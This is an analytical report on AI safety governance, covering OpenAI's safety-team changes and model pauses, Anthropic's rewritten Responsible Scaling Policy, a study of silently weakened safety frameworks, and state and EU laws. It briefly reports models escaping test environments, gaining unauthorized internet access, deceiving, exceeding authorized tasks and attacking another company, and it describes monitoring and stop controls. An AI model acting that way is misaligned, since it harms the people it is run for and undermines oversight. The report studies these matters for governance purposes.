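On August 7 the company announced that it was also slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. After new tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*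 (2026) says this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays" in research. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for desired behavior, stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concludes that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its new safeguards were strong enough for release. Parts of the slowdown therefore lasted only a few weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when the model was safe enough.

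A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the newspaper reported problems with deception and with staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

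The August decision is weak evidence that the new structure works, because it came only about a week after the reported end of the preparedness team, when most of the people who had built the tests were still there. The September decision is somewhat better evidence, since the new structure had been in place for about two months by then.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards at three stages: research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Monitors watch everything the company's most capable research models do, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also said that requiring stronger evidence of safety slows its releases. The company's own description cannot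 show how well these controls work. EconoTimes reported the same day that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped test environments.

Monitoring may be harder to drop than a team because OpenAI now requires it for some of its training and tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it watches. The superalignment team was supposed to get 20% of all the company's computing power, but it depended on executives to hand over that share. An executive who wanted to save on monitoring would have to change the rule or stop the training or tests.

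OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Nuclear operators also accept inspectors from other companies, but they need those inspections to get insurance, whereas OpenAI invited its assessors and could presumably end the arrangement.

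The company made all these changes under heavy outside pressure. Its models had just attacked another company, and members of Congress were demanding answers. The company may be less careful after a long period without a public incident.

### One safety team or specialists throughout the company

People who favor spreading safety staff across a company argue that a central team is often too far from the work. Engineers know things about a model that a separate team may learn late or never. The Next Web points out that a central team can also become a place where warnings are recorded and then ignored. Biological weapons and cyberattacks require different expertise, so it makes some sense for different people to lead the work on each. Superalignment, for example, was a separate team led by a famous scientist, but it could not make other executives give it computing power.

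One argument for a central safety team is that some risks span several specialties. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking, models that ignored their limits and a test environment that failed to contain them. Specialists in each area could reasonably assume that someone else was in charge of the whole problem. A central team also gives employees, regulators and reporters someone to hold responsible. One former OpenAI employee said in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalized that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it.

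Independence is harder to judge. Jain's teams report through Glaese to Chen, who is also responsible for training new models. NASA's safety staff had a similar conflict of interest when they depended on the programs they were supposed to check. But a central team would also report to someone who wants new products, and ultimately to Altman. Moving safety work elsewhere in the company would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

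A company can also combine the two designs by having specialists sit with the engineers while a small separate group decides whether a model goes ahead, much as Microsoft did with its Office of Responsible AI and "champions" in product groups. OpenAI already has most of this arrangement, but the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, so how often management rejects its advice matters most. Safety concerns prevailed in two cases, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had good reason to publicize the first, and much less reason to publicize a case in which managers overruled the group.

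### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches before leaving OpenAI in 2026. He explained why he left in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care.

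Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. Robinson says this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as systems become more capable (TechCrunch, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). Robinson wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. Robinson thought new rules and laws would not be enough (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)).

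OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did so in August and September, but this only partly answers the criticism, because Robinson could still object that OpenAI stops too late. The evidence on that point is mixed. The July pause came after models had attacked Hugging Face, which fits Robinson's description, but OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, not an accident.

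Robinson is one former employee, and outsiders cannot easily measure a company's culture. But Robinson helped write the framework and is unlikely to have misunderstood how it was supposed to work. If Robinson is right, the framework and the safety reports could continue for years while the care behind them declined. There were earlier signs of such a decline. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its time for safety testing from months to days, a description the company called unfair. That month OpenAI also released a model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

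### Turnover, growth and the planned share listing

Leadership turnover explains part of the pattern. Altman was chief executive throughout, apart from a few days in 2023, but leaders one or more levels below him changed. In the Indian textile plants, new managers at those levels did the most damage.

Superalignment and AGI readiness both ended as their leaders left. Turnover mattered, because a team that closes whenever its leader resigns has not become entrenched. But Leike left after long disagreements over priorities and computing power, so the company's choices came before his departure. In 2026 OpenAI closed mission alignment while Achiam was still there and reorganized preparedness while keeping Scandinaro. Heidecke left after the merger with research, so none of these three changes can have been a response to losing a leader. Preparedness had earlier survived two changes of head,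 although OpenAI spread out its work after the second.

Growth made these problems worse. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 a year later. Robinson wrote that someone who had been there three and a half years was among its longest-serving employees. With so many new employees, few people remember why a team exists or what its founders promised, and the team's place on the organization chart may not last long.

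The planned share listing probably contributed to the changes in 2026. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes that summer's executive departures mainly to strategy. A source told Axios that cofounder Greg Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Senior sales and operations executives left too, so the company was not singling out safety. But the listing cannot explain why OpenAI closed two teams in 2024.

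Strategy is the most consistent explanation for the changes to OpenAI's safety teams. The company wanted to train and release models quickly to compete with other developers, and it repeatedly moved safety work closer to the people doing that. Staff departures often determined when a team ended and how much knowledge was lost. Management fashion explains these changes as poorly as it did those to the ethics teams, and OpenAI did not replace its safety work with a newer technique. However, it kept creating teams with ambitious new names, some of which lasted less than two years.

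Counting three closures among four teams over roughly three years gives a yearly drop rate of about 37% (1 − 0.25^(1/3)), higher than the estimates for quality circles. This rate is unreliable because four teams are far too few and they began at different times. It also doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI drops safety practices, since its framework, safety reports and release reviews all continued under changing management.

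## Published safety frameworks at Anthropic and other AI developers

OpenAI closed several safety teams but kept its Preparedness Framework, so the written policy outlasted the people first hired to carry it out. Keeping a framework is limited evidence of commitment, because the developer can rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its best-known safety promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Other developers have loosened many smaller promises, often without clearly telling readers.

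### How a framework works

A typical framework is a set of if-then promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), as Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the third version. ASL-3, for example, called for filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to add the details once it knew more.

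The tests turned out to be the weak part of Anthropic's framework. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. But Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nine months later, after a large randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A company in that zone can add safeguards as a precaution, but it will struggle to persuade others to do the same.

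### From one developer to twelve

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, helped invent these policies. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. Their role was a little like that of Abrahamson's fashion setters, although they wanted the practice to last. Anthropic also wanted other developers to copy it, hoping to start a "race to the top" in which developers would compete to have better safeguards.

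*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. Anthropic published first, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. DeepMind took eight months, though Anthropic says both companies followed within a few months. The South Korean company Naver and the start-up Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024. The other seven (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA) published theirs between February 3 and 17, 2025.

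The AI summit that governments held in Seoul in May 2024 probably helps explain why the frameworks' publication dates are bunched together. Companies that signed voluntary commitments there promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. The first three frameworks came out before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain them.

Learning from results explains little of the frameworks' spread. Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards three months after the last of the twelve developers had published, so the others could copy its framework but could not see how well it worked. Imitation, along with some developers' worry about dangerous models, probably best explains why the early adopters published. The companies that published in February 2025 most likely did so to meet a public deadline.

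Many of the resulting documents were thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores reflect only what companies wrote. But a developer that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more by adopting commitments their peers had already made.

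Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA, five of the twelve developers, have only one labeled version of their frameworks in Zhu's collection, which runs to the summer of 2026. Models changed a great deal in that time, so these documents may play little part in daily work. But if the developers never revised the documents, they have at least not weakened the promises in them.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

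Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI policy research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

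The old promise was weaker than many people thought. From the start, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Zhu found that the same revision also changed Anthropic's original promise to pause or delay whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. Under the new version, if the company could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its published account of the revision didn't mention this change. Some narrower promises to pause training survived until 2026.

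| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it lacked the required safeguards, with an exception for reckless rivals | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by governments | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
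| AI that can do AI research | Anthropic would argue that risks were acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | The threshold is higher, and the argument is a recommendation for the industry |
| Risk reports | None required in this form | Every three to six months |
| Public safety roadmap | None | Goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding |

The remaining promises to delay cover what the policy calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are as good. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to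 start with strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did less, but now starts with weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals do more.

The new risk reports go further than the documents that developers usually publish with a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. They also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if these pose significantly more risk than its public ones. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Two months later, Anthropic gave the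 trust the power to ask for outside review in other cases.

Anthropic kept most of its internal governance measures, including an executive responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures.

The timing of the change to the research threshold looks bad for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) said in a note dated February 10, 2026, that its latest model had not crossed the old threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. But Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was more than the old policy required for a model below the threshold.

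### The case against promising alone

Anthropic's main argument is about competition, and it applies to any unilateral commitment, meaning a promise that a company makes whatever its competitors do. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, not just one.
2. If a careful developer pauses, less careful ones will keep going and overtake it.
3. The careful developer then has less money for safety research and less influence over rivals and governments.
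4. The developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, so the pause may leave the world less safe.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, Futurism reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

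The second and third steps are plausible, but the conclusion depends on the developer being right that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all act on the belief, none of them will pause. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". A pause might also slow other companies down by alarming governments, though Karnofsky doubts this. He expects that in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look deluded, and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

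Anthropic gives other reasons too. It had hoped that governments would require safeguards from all developers by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but federal policy had moved toward competitiveness instead. It also doubted that it could meet the higher requirements alone. It cites the research institute RAND, which considers SL5, the top level on its security scale, currently impossible. But the industry-wide recommendation that replaced Anthropic's next security requirement is roughly SL4, one level lower, so the example is better evidence that the most distant requirements are hard to meet than that the nearest one is.

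Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old policy distorted the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, perhaps for years. He says this created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders can't easily check that.

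He also says that published goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. One ASL-3 goal, making models hard to trick into helping with weapons, was both, and publishing it helped Anthropic get the cooperation it needed from people across the company who had other priorities. The ASL-3 security goal had more mixed results, partly because staff disagreed about whether it required modest, achievable measures or ambitious, unrealistic ones. The ASL-4 goals were so daunting that the same urgency never developed. Staff seemed to have a choice between efforts that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary gradual improvements.

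### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the company wasn't going to keep its promise to pause, they preferred that it admit this now rather than use the exception later, when it would have had a reason to understate the risk. They also valued the risk reports and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

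They still have substantial concerns. Breaking a public promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, so dropping the promise makes it easier for the company to release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic also sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and it didn't promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the work in its roadmap. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

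They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards. Two of the biggest had already given themselves similar flexibility. Zhu's examples include a clause OpenAI added in April 2025 that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it weigh risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lead developers to weaken their safeguards collectively. If each company may match the least careful of the others, one company's lapse can lower the standard for all.

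In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to win over investors and the public. It said Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the center joined the coalition behind the statement, but its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says the center led it. The newsletter also reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

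The signers don't all want the same thing. They include Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has long warned about superintelligent AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team that Twitter closed. But *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists a cofounder of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Some signers run AI companies. The signers' agreement is evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that all of them would have wanted it to keep the promise to pause.

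It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic made these changes "quietly". Anthropic announced that it was ending the pause commitment and defended the decision at length. But it did not announce the 2024 change that Zhu found, and it left many of the smaller changes in version 3.0 out of its explanation.

### What Anthropic has done since

By its own assessment, Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals. By April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised, a fairly easy goal because the projects did not have to succeed. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A harder goal was to develop an in-house method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027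 target.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January. News reports differ on what Anthropic was delaying. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training.

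The policy does not seem to have required the delay. Since April 2026 it has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause when it sees fit, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest version on December 2. Anthropic evidently could slow down without a promise from its rivals, which weakens the strongest form of the competition argument. Its shares even rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky feared, and the company was under heavy criticism at the time.

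Outsiders can't count on another voluntary delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Since version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic's restraint has depended mostly on its willingness.

### How seven developers revised their promises

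A study by Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most detailed record of how frameworks change. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had issued at least two labeled versions, matching each earlier commitment with its later counterpart and looking for new ones. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

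| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully identified by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
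| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Only eight of the changes were moves, and excluding them barely changes the share.

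The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. If they count as changes too, the share of changes that weakened commitments falls to 230 out of 479, or about 48%. Neither percentage shows the true balance, because both weight every commitment equally, and a promise to publish another report does not make up for a lost promise to pause. But ignoring the additions would be misleading, since Anthropic meant its risk reports and roadmap to replace part of what it dropped. The 75% figure also leaves out commitments that didn't change. Developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of all the commitments in the earlier versions.

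Developers removed commitments outright much less often. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, they removed 31 of 361 earlier commitments, or about 9%. The versions were about a year apart on average, so the yearly drop rate is also roughly 9%, close to the 7 to 8% for the Indian weaving plants. The comparison is crude because it leaves out xAI and every developer that issued no second version, and it counts badly weakened commitments as kept.

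### What developers told their readers

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn about each change. Let M be the number of material changes, S the number that the account did not identify at all, and P the number that it identified only partly, for example by naming a group of commitments without saying which way they had moved. The strict "silent revision rate" counts both kinds as silent:

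(S + P) / M = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

The lenient rate counts only the changes that the account missed completely:

S / M = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers thus gave some hint of weakenings about as often as of strengthenings, but they were less likely to make the direction of a weakening clear.

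DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In the next version of its framework, it removed the number and the dates and compared progress only with "historical rates", while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause about outside testing. None of the twelve items in its change log mentioned this. Meta was more open, stating in its change log that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations".

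Longer explanations weren't much more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but Zhu rated 58 of the 86 material changes as unmentioned on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. One of the unmentioned changes removed a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Itemized lists were somewhat more informative, and a redline marks every edit in a copy of the document. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, more than any other developer, but not for its largest revision.

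California's frontier AI law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. It hasn't obviously made revisions clearer. Between the three revisions before that date and the five after it, the strict silent rate rose from 60% to 67% and the lenient rate from 23% to 35%, while the weakening share fell from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few to determine the law's effect.

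### How far to trust the numbers

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and Zhu settled disagreements. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, they largely agreed with Zhu about which changes were material and about their direction. They agreed much less about whether the developer had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a standard measure of agreement, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, though the results are not favorable to it.

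The lenient rate is particularly fragile. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu reexamined the disputed items, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% and the weakening share from 77% to 75%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another. Without those mixed cases, the weakening share is 70%.

The measured rate of silence is partly due to the unit of measurement. When Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusual for a long technical policy.

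Stelling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that some commitments had weakened over time "without clear justification", and that without change logs outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. Their study is not fully independent confirmation of Zhu's, because Zhu used some of their examples to guide the coding. Stelling and colleagues also found that developers often said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, which is such a loose commitment that it is hard to break or weaken.

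### Abandonment, drift, decoupling or learning

Anthropic has acknowledged that it abandoned the pause commitment, and the narrow promises that remain are not equivalent to it. The company kept the framework, which still shapes its safeguards and now requires more reporting.

A change of leader can't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise, because Amodei was chief executive both then and when the company adopted the policy. Karnofsky, who led the revision, joined the company full-time only in January 2025, but he had already helped devise such policies and advised Anthropic on this one. He began pushing for the change a month after joining, and it took him about a year, which suggests that the old version had become at least somewhat entrenched.

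Learning from experience explains some of the changes in version 3.0. Anthropic had found that its thresholds were ambiguous, and it kept the ASL-3 safeguards that had proved workable. But it had never tried to meet the higher requirements, so its case for dropping them rests on a forecast of how burdensome they would be and what rivals would do. Competition was therefore probably the larger cause. Fashion is a poor explanation because concern about dangerous AI was not fading. Anthropic did, however, act like a fashion leader by introducing new kinds of documents after eleven other companies had copied its first one.

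The smaller changes are best described as drift. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished some tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. In April 2026 it described the changes in version 3.1 as minor, but Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one. Each change had a reasonable justification. Other developers made similar changes. Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework at least once a year instead of every six months, and xAI replaced a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty with a general statement about acceptable risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat beyond these frameworks, including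 from earlier bans on military work.

Zhu thinks decoupling explains the silence better, because developers were quieter about changes that made them look bad. That is possible, but the difference nearly disappears on the lenient measure. Also, decoupling is a gap between policy and practice, and neither Zhu nor Stelling and colleagues observed anyone at work. For ASL-3, evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way, because the policy led people to build safeguards they might not have built otherwise. Nobody outside the five developers that have never revised their frameworks seems to know whether anyone still uses them.

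## Laws that require AI developers to keep a safety framework

AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily, and any of them could have dropped theirs. California has required the largest developers to keep a framework since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's rules, which date from August 2025, allow other ways to comply, but its code of practice is built around a framework. A new chief executive can therefore no longer simply cancel the framework, although companies still decide most of what they commit to in it.

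### What the three sets of rules require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Amazon and NVIDIA, for example, exceed the revenue threshold, but the law applies to them only if they have trained a model that also exceeds the computing threshold.

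A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its own models internally. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of risks from internal use.

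The law concerns only "catastrophic" risks, those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally banned developers from releasing a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly outside audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments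 of March 2026 removed the ban and the audit and copied much of the text of California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also cut the highest fines by 90%.

New York did add a regulator with some protection from budget cuts. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce reporting, write further rules and charge developers for its running costs, so closing it would save the state little money.

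Developers can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, but they can also show this in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, although the code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework whose stated purpose is to ensure that the risks from their models are acceptable, and neither American law sets a similar standard.

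| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Routine review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months |
| After a material change | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | Same as California | Write a changelog and send the update to the AI Office within five business days |
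| Protection for staff who report problems | Special protection for safety staff | None in the act | General whistleblower law |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to Zhu, the code requires the changelog to state how and why the framework changed.

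California protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a serious catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

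*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protections. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a serious danger may not be illegal.

### Could a developer delete a promise to pause?

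Suppose that in 2027 a company subject to all three sets of rules has a framework promising to pause training whenever its safeguards are not ready. A new chief executive wants to remove the promise. The company would have to do the following:

1. Keep the promise until it has changed the framework, because breaking its own framework violates both state laws.
2. Publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.
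3. Record the change in its European changelog and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.
4. Stop telling anyone that it has promised to pause, because both state laws ban misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

No regulator has to approve the deletion beforehand. California's attorney general could sue if the company missed the deadline, left out one of the ten subjects or gave a misleading reason. But a promise to pause isn't one of the ten subjects, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so the company could apparently just say that its competitors never made the same promise.

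New York's new office could demand more information, but its explicit power to add requirements covers only reporting and publication. The original RAISE Act would have made more difference, because it would have banned companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, whatever their frameworks promised.

The European Commission comes closest to having a veto. It could argue that without the pause, the framework no longer keeps risks acceptable. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model and order a recall. But it would probably act against a particular model or the company's risk management as a whole. The company could reply that its other safeguards are good enough and might never have to restore the promise.

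The American deadline may also let a company delete the promise, release a model and publish the new framework weeks later, because the 30 days run from the change. A court might decide that the published promise still applied during those weeks, but the text doesn't settle the question. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face the penalty, one with $500 million in revenue.

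### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

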